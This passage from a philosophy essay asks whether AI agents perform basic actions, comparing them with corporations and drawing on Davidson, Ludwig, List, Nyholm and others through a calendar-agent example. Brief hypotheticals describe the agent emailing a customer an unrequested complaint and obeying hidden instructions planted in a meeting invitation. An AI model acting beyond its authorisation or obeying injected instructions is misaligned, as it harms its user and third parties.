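8. Corporate responsibility is therefore a poor model for AI responsibility, and anyone who thinks an AI system is responsible should argue for that directly.

The conclusion leaves open whether such a direct argument would succeed. Bhargava and Velasquez call it an open question whether we can or should hold AI systems responsible, and they doubt that blaming current ones has any point. They ask whether we should give a self-driving car a virus as punishment for killing someone, and they compare doing so to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

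The second premise is the important one for basic action, and they defend it with an example about mortgages. A racist programmer builds an AI system that approves home loans, and its approvals follow a racist pattern. He later gives up his racist beliefs, but the pattern of approvals stays the same. If all the members of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, the organisation would change too, because they would begin to remove its racist policies.

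The comparison in this example is imperfect because the programmer is not part of the loan system in the way that employees are part of a bank. He is more like the bank's founder, whose change of heart after retiring wouldn't change the bank either. Continuing to operate after such a change of heart also doesn't show that something is an agent, since a landmine stays armed after the soldier who laid it becomes a pacifist. A strike would be a better test. If everyone at a traditional bank stays home, the bank approves no loans, but the loan system will keep approving them as long as it has power.

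A strike also raises a difficulty for premise 1, which Bhargava and Velasquez say neither side disputes. A bank that uses the loan system could go on approving loans while its whole staff was on strike. The bank might then be acting through the people who set the system up, or the system might itself be one of the agents through which the bank acts. Someone who believes in AI actions should probably choose the second explanation.

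Bhargava and Velasquez do not discuss basic actions, but their second premise implies that if refusing a loan is an AI system's action, the system has a basic action. When a bank refuses a loan by having a clerk write a letter, the chain of actions ends with something the clerk does. If the loan system refuses it and no other agent acts in between, the chain can end only with something the system does.

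Bhargava and Velasquez characterise an AI agent as a device that can make decisions "about its actions" on its own, so they assume from the start that it acts, which is a large assumption. If no other agent acts between the system and the result, that rules out one other candidate for the agent, but there may still be no agent at all, as when a smoke alarm goes off without anybody's help.

### Excuses, and whether the corporation did it

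Premises 4 and 5 are the two claims about why acting through members undermines a corporation's responsibility. Premise 4 concerns cases like the Ford Pinto, in which we can suppose that the people who caused the harm are to blame for it. Defenders of corporate responsibility also attribute those people's beliefs and intentions to the company and blame it on that basis. Bhargava and Velasquez object that the company had no way to reject what its members put into it. They compare it to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he cannot help doing some terrible thing.

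The comparison creates a problem for premise 7. The neuroscientist's victim acts directly, with his own arms, but he has an excuse because someone else gave him intentions he couldn't refuse. The loan system is in much the same position with respect to its programmer, so acting directly does not remove this excuse. At best, it helps to show that the refusal of the loan was the system's act.

The second claim concerns cases in which no individual is to blame, as may be true of a large oil spill. Some philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, think this leaves a "responsibility deficit" that the corporation should fill. Bhargava and Velasquez insist on first asking whether the corporation performed the act. If someone sprays "ugly" on a Mondrian in a museum, I didn't do it just because I was in the building and capable of vandalism. Wanting the result isn't enough either, since a man who plans to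 rob a shop but finds that someone else already has is not the robber.

To attribute a member's deed to a corporation, we would also need to explain how the corporation's intentions brought the deed about in the right way. It is not enough that the member caused the harm and the corporation had the matching intention. In their example, a Mafia don intends to kill a rival named Sollozo at a wedding. The toddler in the don's arms shoots Sollozo dead while playing with a gun he mistakes for his toy. The don did not commit this murder, even though he wanted Sollozo dead. An order from the corporation may not provide the missing explanation. The people who issue the order are the same people whose attitudes make up the corporation's, so it is hard to see who is ordering whom.

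They also complain that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. Suppose we learned that a foreign official's mole inside BP had caused the spill. We would stop blaming BP, but a theory that assigns blame to the company whenever no individual deserves it can't explain what we had been wrong about.

The calendar case has no counterpart to the toddler, since no other agent acts between the model's computation and the tool call. This makes it easier to say whose action the call was, if it was an action. But the robbery example still applies. Suppose the reasoning text ends with the conclusion that Thursday's meeting must be cancelled, but the consultant's assistant phones the client and cancels it before the system writes the call. The outcome fits the plan, but the system didn't bring it about.

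### Where an act originates

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez argued that, leaving aside negligence and omissions, responsibility for an act belongs to whoever the act "originates" in. An act originates in an agent only if the agent formed the intention or plan to bring it about, perhaps with others' help, and carried it out through bodily movements under his or her direct control. A corporation has no mind to form an intention and no body that it controls as I control my arm, so its acts originate in its members.

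Taken literally, the requirement of bodily movement also excludes the calendar agent. But the requirement seems to matter because people control their bodies directly, and a defender of AI actions could argue that the text a system produces plays the same role as the arm. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich (2018) offers some support for this by dividing the usual view that action needs a body into three assumptions and arguing that giving up each one allows a different kind of disembodied action. He applies this to groups as well as to human–machine interaction, though, so anyone who wants to include AI systems and exclude companies must drop the requirement of a body but keep that of direct control.

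In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez also argued that individual members are always causally responsible for any corporate act. Programmers and users are likewise among the causes of whatever an AI system does, but their acts are related to the result differently. When an officer signs a lease, that counts as the company signing it, by what Goldman would call conventional generation. A programmer's typing may have ended years before a loan system refused anyone, and although it helped cause the refusals, it did not count as refusing anyone.

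The other thesis is that corporations have only "as if" intentions, so talking about their intentions could be useful without being literally true. A critic can say the same about the calendar agent, and showing that the agent acts directly would not answer the objection. Whether action requires real intentions is a separate dispute.

### Groups as agents without basic actions

Velasquez's argument is about blame. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, reaches a similar view of groups from the grammar of sentences about action, and his account uses basic actions explicitly. To be the agent of anything, he holds, one must perform some basic action, of which one is then the "primitive agent". Leaving out the times, his analysis is

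agent(x, e) if and only if, for some event f, primitive-agent(x, f) and R(f, e).

R is the relation that must hold between the basic event f and the result e for the verb to apply. For some verbs, f must cause e. For others, f must be part of e or help constitute it, as moving a pawn helps constitute a game of chess. Many verbs require direct causing, meaning that e did not come about primarily through another agent. For example, a woman who hires an assassin causes a death but does not kill the victim herself.

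"We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one, or that we built one together. On the first reading, for each of us there is an event that was that person's building of a boat. On the second, there is a single event of boat-building of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent. The two readings differ only in the order of "each of us" and "there is an event". The agents are individuals on both readings, and the sentence doesn't require a further agent called "we".

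Institutions seem harder to treat this way. The United States Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896 and reversed itself in 1954, when none of the earlier justices was still serving, so one lasting agent can seem to have made both rulings. Ludwig answers that membership of the court is relative to a time, so the justices serving in 1896 were the agents of the first ruling and those serving in 1954 were the agents of the second. *From plural to institutional agency* (Ludwig 2017) extends the approach to corporations and states.

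If only primitive agents are agents, then strictly speaking groups do nothing. Ludwig allows a looser sense in which a team of carpenters has a primitive action, which is the sum of its members' basic actions. He also considers conjoined twins who share an arm and clench its fist together. Each twin is a primitive agent of the clenching, but the pair is not, because only the individual twins have intentions directed at it.

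Blomberg (2019), in *From Simple to Composite Agency*, thinks this is too strict. He argues that some primitive actions are collective, and that an action composed of several primitive ones is as much an action as they are. Ludwig (2019), in *Individual and Collective Action*, accepts that the difference between simple and composite actions matters, but denies that it gives groups actions in the same sense as individuals. If Blomberg is right, having a basic action would not distinguish AI systems from every group.

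Ludwig denies that groups are agents because other agents perform the actions attributed to them. A single language model contains no such agents, only arithmetic. (Some models pass each token to specialised parts of the network that engineers call "experts", but these are no more agents than a computer chip is.) So his reason for denying that a company really acts does not apply to the calendar agent. His positive account may exclude it anyway, since he says that we are primitive agents of what we can bring about simply by willing it.

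### List's parallel

Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Pettit, compared group agents to AI systems in 2021 and again in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), where he calls them two examples of a similar phenomenon. He thinks a suitably organised group can meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires, with "hardware" that is social rather than electronic. Kuipers argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) that corporations fit a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent.

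*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports List's definition of an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment based on both. The calendar agent represents a clash on Thursday, has the goal of a tidy calendar, and makes tool calls accordingly. A company's accounts represent how things are, its business plan encodes its goals, and it acts through its staff.

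List and Pettit's best evidence for group agents comes from decisions that do not match what the members think. Suppose three directors will close a factory only if it is losing money and a buyer is available. The first director believes both conditions are met, the second believes only that the factory is losing money, and the third believes only that a buyer is available. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the company closes the factory, although two of the three directors believe the conditions have not both been met. The decision therefore seems to belong to the company rather than to any majority of its directors.

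But this is evidence about who holds the view, not about who acts on it. Each director still has to raise a hand, and someone still has to lock the gates. Ludwig remarks that whether a group fits a functional description of an agent has nothing to do with what makes "the group did it" true. Bhargava and Velasquez grant, for the sake of argument, that corporations have beliefs and intentions, but find no connection between these and the act. List's definition leaves open whether an agent may interact with its environment through other agents, so it doesn't establish that connection.

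The best argument that AI systems perform actions would combine the two sides' views, though neither side makes it. We would have reason to call the calendar agent an agent because it meets List's conditions, and to call the tool call its own action because it acts directly. A company can use only the first half of this argument, because it acts through other agents. The argument is weakest in claiming that the system has a goal, since the goal might be the consultant's and belong to the system only in the "as if" sense.

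Even List does not infer responsibility directly from agency. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, he worries that treating AI systems as agents will leave gaps in responsibility, and he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers design it to be moral or someone agrees to assume liability. The paper itself calls the demand for moral AI too onerous.

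### Systems that delegate, wait and hire

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote in 2019 about systems that worked alone. Premise 2 is much less secure for the many systems that now pass tasks to other AI agents. Suppose the calendar agent has no mail tool, so it writes "cancel Thursday politely" to a second AI agent, which words the email and makes the tool call that sends it.

If the second agent is only a program, the calendar agent has used a tool and acts as directly as before. But someone who thinks the calendar agent is an agent can hardly call another system built the same way only a program. For that person, premise 2 is false here, because the calendar agent did not write the email but got it sent through another agent, rather as Ludwig's client gets someone killed. The calendar agent did write the instruction, and nobody else's act came between the model and those words, so writing the instruction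 would still be a direct action and could still be a basic one.

A calendar agent that delegates is therefore still unlike a company. A manager who delegates everything still speaks or types, while a company does nothing comparable itself. Bhargava and Velasquez sometimes put their premise more cautiously, saying that AI systems do not *need* to act through other agents. Even that is false of a calendar agent that has to send an email but has no mail tool. But the agent still does some things without needing another agent, which is all that a basic action requires.

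Both agents may run on the same model, which makes it less clear that there are two of them. Counting agents by run, each with its own input and task, gives a more sensible answer about who did what than counting them by network. If we count by network, the calendar agent has left a note for itself, but all customers' assistants running on that network are also one agent, so a cancellation made for one customer would count as an act of every other customer's assistant.

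If "the system" means the whole team, it does not act directly, because it consists of agents and acts through them. Imagine that three AI agents assess mortgages by the directors' method, voting separately on whether the income is sufficient and whether the property is sound. They could approve a loan that two of the three would have refused. Each agent would cast its own votes directly, but neither the team nor any agent in it would directly approve the loan. List's comparison with corporations fits well here, and premises 4 and 5 raise the same problem for the team as for a bank. What many AI agents are responsible for together is a separate question.

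If the harness holds the cancellation until the consultant clicks "approve", her click is a necessary step in sending it. The system is like a secretary who drafts a letter for someone else to sign. It proposes the cancellation directly but does not directly cancel, even if the consultant approves sixty such requests an hour and reads none of them. A harness could instead send the email after ten minutes unless she objects. If she does nothing, no act of hers comes between the tool call and the email, so the system sends it as directly as it would have without the delay. She may well be to blame for not looking, which is an omission rather than an act.

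People can also carry out the task. Suppose the client never reads email, and the calendar agent pays a courier through a website to take him a printed note. The system has the note delivered, but the courier delivers it. Bhargava and Velasquez say that a man who begs his friend to punch a rude barista may be responsible for the pressure he applied but not for the punch. Similarly, posting the job and writing the note could be the system's direct actions.

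Mere dependence on other people doesn't decide any of these cases, because other people's acts can make an action possible without being the means by which the agent performs it. Every AI system needs engineers to keep the power on, just as a patient on a ventilator needs nurses, but the patient doesn't dictate a letter through her nurses. The consultant's request to tidy the calendar is harder to classify because it did more than keep the system running, and some philosophers would say that the consultant was acting through the system.

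## The view that people act through the system

The consultant typed "tidy up my calendar" and pressed Enter, and her client later read in an email that their Thursday meeting was off. Many people would say that pressing Enter was the last thing anyone did. On this view, the tokens, the tool call and the email were effects of that action. If anyone cancelled the meeting, she did, and her basic action was moving her fingers.

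This view is attractive because we don't have to decide whether arithmetic can amount to an action. Davidson said that people only ever move their bodies and that the rest is up to nature. On this view, the rest includes the software.

But an engineer at the company that built the system also pressed a key, to release it, and the meeting wouldn't have been cancelled if he hadn't. It would still be odd to say that he cancelled the meeting by releasing the software, just as a gunsmith doesn't shoot anyone by selling a rifle, because the customer decides how to use the product. The engineer is a better candidate for having cancelled the meeting when the customer decides nothing. Suppose the agent ships with a setting already on that thins out crowded weeks every Sunday night by cancelling meetings, and the consultant has never opened the settings page. Then the last relevant thing anyone did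 was turn that setting on.

People who hold this view disagree about whether the system is an instrument (like a thermostat), a proxy that acts in someone's name, or a partner that acts together with people. These three versions have different implications for whether the system itself has basic actions.

### The system as an instrument

A man sets his thermostat to 20 degrees and goes to bed. The boiler comes on at four in the morning, while he is asleep. He has heated the house by turning a dial, even though he did not know when the boiler would come on. The result is still his doing despite the delay and despite the mechanism reacting to conditions he knows nothing about.

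The same holds for more complicated devices. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software cleaned the exhaust only during the test, so emissions on the road reached as much as 40 times the legal limit. The fraud could not have worked without the software, but the argument about blame concerned engineers and managers, not the software.

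An important difference, however, is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote the instructions that cheated the test, but nobody wrote an instruction to cancel Thursday's meeting. A thermostat's dial sets the temperature at which the boiler lights, while the request "tidy up my calendar" doesn't determine whether any meeting will be cancelled.

On Davidson's account, a person can be the agent of something she didn't intend to do. The officer who wanted tea still sank the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button on purpose. The consultant likewise cancelled the meeting, though not intentionally, because she pressed Enter on purpose.

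This reasoning can fail when another agent is involved, as when Smith shoots Clifford at Jones's prompting. Whether the consultant cancelled the meeting by pressing Enter therefore depends on whether the calendar agent is more like the torpedo or more like Smith. On the instrument view, it is like the torpedo, but we can't use the view as evidence for this, because the dispute is about which comparison is right.

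Defenders of this view need a separate reason to deny that the system acts. A common argument is that we hold people responsible to make them take care, and that blaming a machine makes nobody more careful. This is a good reason to blame the consultant or the company, but it doesn't show who acted. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots cannot be morally responsible because, as products of engineering, they lack the necessary kind of autonomy. Even if that is right, robots might still act, since small children act without being morally responsible. A more direct reason would be that the system has no intentions and that nothing acts without intentions, but that claim needs its own defence.

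The instrument view does handle sabotage well. Suppose a competitor sends the consultant an invitation with hidden instructions for any AI system that reads it to cancel Thursday's meetings, and the calendar agent follows them. It seems right that the competitor cancelled the meetings, using the consultant's system much as he might have used a phone she had left on a table.

### Acting in someone's name

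When a company's press officer announces a merger, the company has announced it. Her words count as the company's because its directors authorised her to speak for it, even though they did not cause her lips to move. The calendar agent writes from the consultant's account and signs with her name. Her client will complain that she cancelled on him again. According to the proxy view, he is right that she cancelled, because she authorised the agent to write for her.

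The difference between an instrument and a proxy matters when the agent does something the person didn't authorise. The consultant gave the agent authority over her calendar. If it also emails her landlord to end her lease, her pressing Enter caused that email as much as it caused the cancellation, but she gave no one authority to do that. On the proxy view, the email to the landlord therefore isn't hers, though the email to the client is.

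The basic action is harder to identify. If the consultant's secretary phones the client to cancel, the secretary's basic action is moving her lips, and her speaking counts as the consultant's cancelling. If the calendar agent is a proxy in the same sense, its tool call could be a basic action of its own, and people would not be the only ones acting.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to compare the agent to a rubber stamp of the consultant's signature. A stamp performs no action, but a stamped letter can still commit the person whose signature it bears. This comparison turns the proxy view into the instrument view with an added rule about whose name an output carries. A stamp is also less like the agent than a secretary is, because whoever uses a stamp has normally chosen the letter.

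### Promising by emitting a sentence

Philosophers have worked out the proxy view in most detail for speech acts, such as asserting, promising and ordering, which people perform by saying something. A man who says "I'll send the slides by noon" promises to send them by uttering that sentence. Goldman called this conventional generation, because a convention makes the utterance count as a promise. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, the candidate for a basic action is emitting the words. Promising, if anybody promised, is a further act done by emitting them, so someone else could be making the promise through the chatbot's words.

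Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that most philosophers who have written about chatbot speech attribute a chatbot's promises to people. Philip Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and places ultimate responsibility with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say that text-generating systems perform proxy speech acts for the engineers who designed them. Löhr accepts this for simple voice assistants. For example, if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology.

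He thinks the account fails for an assistant that keeps learning after its owner buys it. His example is an imaginary "Alexa 2.0", whose manual warns that it will take about a year to adapt and will make mistakes meanwhile. The assistant says that a film starts at eight, which is true in Hong Kong, but the owner is in Amsterdam. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out but doesn't.

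Promises and assertions normally give a particular person a claim on another. If you tell a friend that the bank opens on Sundays and it doesn't, she can complain to you in a way that a stranger can't. So the owner of Alexa 2.0 ought to have a complaint against someone. Löhr argues that the complaint can't be against Amazon, because the device is working as the manual said it would, and because Amazon's engineers can neither control nor predict its particular statements. No human being is a better candidate. That leaves the assistant, which doesn't seem able to answer for anything. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, in which case we would have no words for what they do. He prefers to broaden the idea.

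The claim about control is the weakest part of this argument. A company can't control or predict everything its press officer says either, yet her statements commit it as long as she keeps to her brief. Amazon seems to avoid being committed by the device's statements because it told customers in the manual not to rely on the device for the first year. If so, the gap exists because Amazon refused to authorise the statements, and Amazon could close it by agreeing to stand behind them.

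Perhaps there is no promise where nobody has authorised one. When a talking doll says "I'll always be your friend", nobody wonders who is bound by it. We can say that the doll played a recorded sentence, and we could similarly say that Alexa 2.0 displayed the wrong time. Löhr concedes in a note that an utterance may count as a promise without having the usual consequences for what people owe each other. That makes it harder to argue that chatbots do not speak because nobody is bound by what they say. There is still the practical problem that people rely on an assistant's sentences as they never would on a doll's.

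A simpler difficulty for the proxy view is that the calendar agent also writes to the consultant. It tells her, "I'll check on Friday that the room is still free." If the agent speaks for her, she has made a promise to herself. We could say that it speaks for the company that runs it when it writes to her, and for her when it writes to anyone else, but then whom it speaks for changes from one message to the next. This problem doesn't arise with a human assistant, who can also speak for herself.

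### Words without speech acts

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen accepts that a language model can utter "It is raining" and that the words mean that it is raining, but he denies that the model asserts anything by uttering them. If he is right, emitting a sentence could still be a basic action, but the model could not promise or assert anything by doing so.

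His argument starts from a claim by the computer scientist Judea Pearl about what data can teach. Between 1600 and 1836, rain on a given day in Murcia, in Spain, was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. Economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and that droughts also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation,

P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

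does not imply

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain).

The first line means that rain is more likely when we observe people praying. The second means that rain would be more likely if someone intervened to make them pray. Pearl holds that no system can derive statements of the second kind from statements of the first unless it starts with some assumptions about causes. According to Tiehen, language models start with no such assumptions and learn only which words tend to occur together.

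Tiehen then argues that understanding minds requires understanding causes, because it involves knowing, for example, that beliefs and desires lead to action. He adapts an account of assertion from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this account, someone who asserts that it is raining says so with the intention of making a hearer believe it, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. A model that has no grasp of belief cannot intend this. Tiehen takes no position on whether models have other kinds of intentions.

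Tiehen acknowledges that the premise about causes is controversial. It fits a model that has learned only from a fixed collection of text. But developers can also train models by trial and error, letting them make tool calls and rewarding the ones that work. A model trained this way learns from the results of its own tool calls as well as from text, so Pearl's argument doesn't obviously apply to it.

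Some evidence also suggests that models can reason about minds. Tiehen cites a 2024 study in which the language model GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of mental states (what one person thinks another hopes, and so on), compared with 82% for human adults. He replies that a model could get this score by learning how words like "believe" and "want" relate to each other, without understanding what they stand for. His reply shows that the score doesn't prove understanding, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

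Tiehen's account of assertion may require too much of speakers. Three-year-olds usually fail simple tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief, yet they routinely tell people things. Tiehen mentions a rival account, on which asserting something means expressing a belief. If a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief, Tiehen's argument fails.

Strawson's account also makes it hard to assign the assertion to a person. The client reads "I'm afraid Thursday no longer works for me" while the consultant is at lunch. The consultant has no intention about that sentence, although she may want people to believe whatever her assistant tells them. A human secretary would have had the specific intention. If the model can't have it and the consultant doesn't, perhaps nobody asserted anything, even though the client reasonably relied on the email. Defenders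 of the proxy view would therefore do better to say that the email counts as the consultant's assertion because she authorised it, whatever she intended.

### Acting together

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a sort, but that they act together with people and not on their own. He distinguishes several kinds of agency. The simplest, which he calls "basic agency" (unrelated to basic actions), is pursuing a goal within a limited domain on the basis of representations of one's surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under a supervisor who can stop them or take over. Responsible agents can understand criticism of their actions and either defend those actions or change them. Nyholm thinks that a self-driving car is a supervised agent but not a responsible one.

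Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays while a parent keeps an eye on her is acting on her own. If the parent tells her to rake leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are acting together, even though she does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake, because people choose where it goes and can intervene. He also imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative, with the child holding the gun. They rob it together, but the adult is the one we would hold responsible.

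The calendar agent fits this description well, since the consultant gave it the task and can stop it. But when a parent tells a child to rake leaves, it is the child who moves her arms. People who act together each do their own part. If the consultant and the agent tidy the calendar together, the tool call is part of what the agent does, and it could be one of the agent's basic actions. This version therefore gives up the idea that only people act, though it still assigns responsibility only to them.

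It is also doubtful whether a car collaborates with anyone. People who do something together normally know that they are doing so, adjust to one another and complain if someone fails to do their part. Nyholm requires much less for collaboration. A thermostat pursues a goal using a representation of the temperature, for a person who set the goal and can turn the thermostat off. If that is enough for collaboration, then "acting together with" a machine may mean little more than using it.

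We could require more of a partner, such as being able to find out what the other wants and take it into account. Language models would do better at this than the cars Nyholm discusses, because the calendar agent can ask which of two meetings matters more and act on the answer. We might also expect a partner to care how the calendar turns out, and this behavior wouldn't show that the agent does.

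Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, take a similar view of automated healthcare because a robot can act only in conjunction with the people who deploy and maintain it. The robot does depend on these people, but depending on people is not the same as acting together with them.

### Agency as something people attribute

Drawing on sociology and anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that it is a mistake to look for an agent somewhere in a chain of people and machines, as we have done so far. They see agency as something people attribute to one another in social life, rather than a property that a model has or lacks. On this view, whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the setting.

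Timaite and Castelle draw on the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to behave in a certain way, and having a duty to do so. Accountability requires other people who can demand an answer. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control, but only one included any form of accountability.

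In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can grammatically mark a person who throws a rock differently from a person who falls. Anthropologists can use such markings as another clue to whom the speakers regard as an agent.

On this account, we find out whether the tool call was an action by looking at how people treat the system, not by examining the network or the harness. Timaite and Castelle think today's systems do badly by this standard. They see little point in blaming a model that doesn't keep learning, and they doubt that a model's explanations reveal why it did what it did. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return.

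Some who hold this view warn that companies benefit from convincing the public that their products are agents, because blame could then shift from the company to the product. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes while keeping humans responsible, so it may be able to prevent this shift.

The evidence shows that people attribute agency differently in different places, but some of those attributions could still be mistaken. People once put pigs on trial. If attributing agency were enough to create it, those pigs would have been agents for as long as their accusers thought they were. The warning about companies also seems to assume that they would be misleading the public about something. Timaite and Castelle could answer that the harm lies in leaving victims without a remedy rather than in a false belief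 about machines. That would be a good reason to be careful about calling things agents, but not a reason to think that calling something an agent makes it one.

A castaway who gathers firewood also acts, though no one is there to hold him responsible. The social account works better for press officers and other proxies, who speak for someone only because people recognise their authority. It works less well for moving a finger, and so for the part of conduct that basic actions are supposed to explain.

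### Outputs that nobody asked for

The hardest cases for the view that people act through the system are outputs that nobody requested or expected. Suppose that while tidying the consultant's calendar, the agent emails her largest customer to complain about how many meetings he books. On this view, did she complain to her customer?

Defenders of the view reply that the unforeseen effects of a tool are still effects of using it. In Nyholm's example, someone who chooses to use equipment that he knows is dangerous and runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though he can't predict or control it. Löhr quotes a harder case from Andreas Matthias, who started the debate about such gaps in responsibility in 2004. A lift that learns from traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer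 says that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. For Nyholm, this unpredictability doesn't by itself excuse the people who chose to use the lift, though it would matter whether they had any reason to expect trouble.

The reply is convincing about who is responsible, but not about who acted. A woman who lets her dog off the lead, knowing it is aggressive, may be entirely to blame when it attacks a jogger, but she didn't attack him. Similarly, the complaint isn't the consultant's just because she should answer for it.

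The three versions give different answers about that email. If the system is an instrument, the consultant sent the email unintentionally, just as the officer unintentionally sank the ship. She may not have complained, though, because complaining seems to require knowing that one is doing it. If the system is a proxy, the complaint isn't hers, because she didn't authorise any complaint. If she and the system were acting together, the email wasn't part of their joint action, so it looks like something the system did on its own.

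Nyholm admits that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of their machines and could no longer stop or correct them. He has no such worry about a military robot that officers and engineers have put on the battlefield. The calendar agent is similar, because the company released it and the consultant set it to work. The company is also less able than the consultant to claim surprise. Nobody could have predicted this particular complaint, but a company with a million customers can expect some of its agents to send unwanted emails.

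## The view that nothing is an action without intention

If every action requires an intention and the calendar agent has none, then nobody has complained when the agent, without being asked, emails a customer a complaint about his meetings. The consultant didn't complain, and the agent would be no more able to complain than a jammed car horn is.

### Reasons as causes

A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants it to taste better and believes that sage will improve it. Davidson calls such a pair of states a "primary reason". The want can be any favourable attitude towards a kind of action, from a moral principle to a passing urge. Davidson calls all of these "pro attitudes". The two states together explain why adding the sage appealed to the cook, even if the sage ruins the stew.

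An agent's reasons also have to cause what he does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he thinks Gus could sell him. Either want would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. According to Davidson, the difference can only be that wanting a haircut caused him to go and wanting a soda did not.

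The cook doesn't have to think any of this through. Davidson accepts that people often act intentionally without deliberating, as long as they have attitudes from which they could have reasoned to the action. The calendar agent's tool call could therefore be intentional even if the agent wrote no reasoning text. But 400 tokens of reasoning about a clash on Thursday don't make the call intentional unless they express or produce the right states.

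Later versions of the theory add a third state, intention, to belief and desire. Someone can want clean teeth for years, and believe that she needs a dentist to clean them, but not go until she forms an intention to go. Davidson came to accept that an intention is more than a belief and a desire. In what the philosopher David Velleman called the "standard story" of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the movement.

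### The climber

Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His want and his belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but Davidson says that he didn't let go intentionally, and he seems not to have acted at all.

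Philosophers call this deviant causation. It can also occur later in the causal chain, as in Daniel Bennett's story of a man who shoots at an enemy and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Firing the gun was an action, but it is hard to say that the man killed his enemy intentionally.

The calendar agent could go wrong in the same way as the climber. Its input might contain the email call it made to cancel on the same client last time, also on a Thursday. Suppose the agent plans to cancel again, and the phrases in its reasoning text are so similar to those around the old call that the model copies that call by mistake. The plan causes the message, and the message cancels Thursday as planned, but the agent would have sent the same message if the clash had been on Friday.

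Some philosophers try to exclude such cases by requiring the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the climber's hands would have opened the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a latch fastening it to his hips. The copied call also fails this kind of test.

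Davidson despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is, and philosophers still disagree about it. If the theory is correct, every action must have the right mental causes, so a tool call without them is not an action. But we can't use the theory alone to show that a tool call is an action, because a belief and a desire may cause the call in the wrong way, as in the climber's case.

### Direct but not done

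Applied to the calendar agent, the theory gives the following argument.

1. Nothing is a basic action unless it is an action.
2. Nothing is an action unless it is intentional under some description.
3. Nothing is intentional under a description unless the agent's own belief and pro attitude, or its own intention, caused it in the right way.
4. The calendar agent has no beliefs, pro attitudes or intentions of its own.
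5. So nothing the calendar agent does is a basic action.

A sneeze comes directly from a person, but it merely happens to her, because she has no reason for it. By the same argument, if the calendar agent has no intentions, its tool call is not an action, however directly it comes from the system.

The cancellation can be the agent's unintentional action, as sinking the *Bismarck* was the officer's, only if the agent did something on purpose, even if that was just writing some text.

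The second and third premises are Davidson's. The fourth comes from Longin (2020), *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, and relies on a distinction between internal and external intentionality. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, as a belief can be about the weather, and isn't limited to intentions. A map has external intentionality, since it is about a city only because people made it so. Internal intentionality arises from the system itself. Longin thinks that Davidson's theory requires the internal kind and that no current AI system has it.

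However, in the essays that set out the theory, Davidson describes what a belief and a pro attitude must do but doesn't require them to come from any particular source. So the claim that states supplied from outside can't be the right causes needs a separate defence.

### Sampling and commitment

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) offers such a defence, though its conclusion is about moral responsibility, not action. Keshet argues that only an agent who can bear commitments is morally responsible, which requires intrinsic intentionality (much the same as Longin's internal kind) and a capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. Keshet holds that language models have neither, so responsibility for what they produce stays with designers, users and institutions.

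Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality by contrasting a thought with a thermometer reading. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

Similarly, someone committed to keeping a promise can tell whether she has kept it, and can stand by it or repudiate it. When someone causes harm during an epileptic seizure, the movement expresses no commitment, and we don't normally blame him. In Keshet's view, a model's outputs express no commitment either, since the model has no standpoint from which to endorse or disown them.

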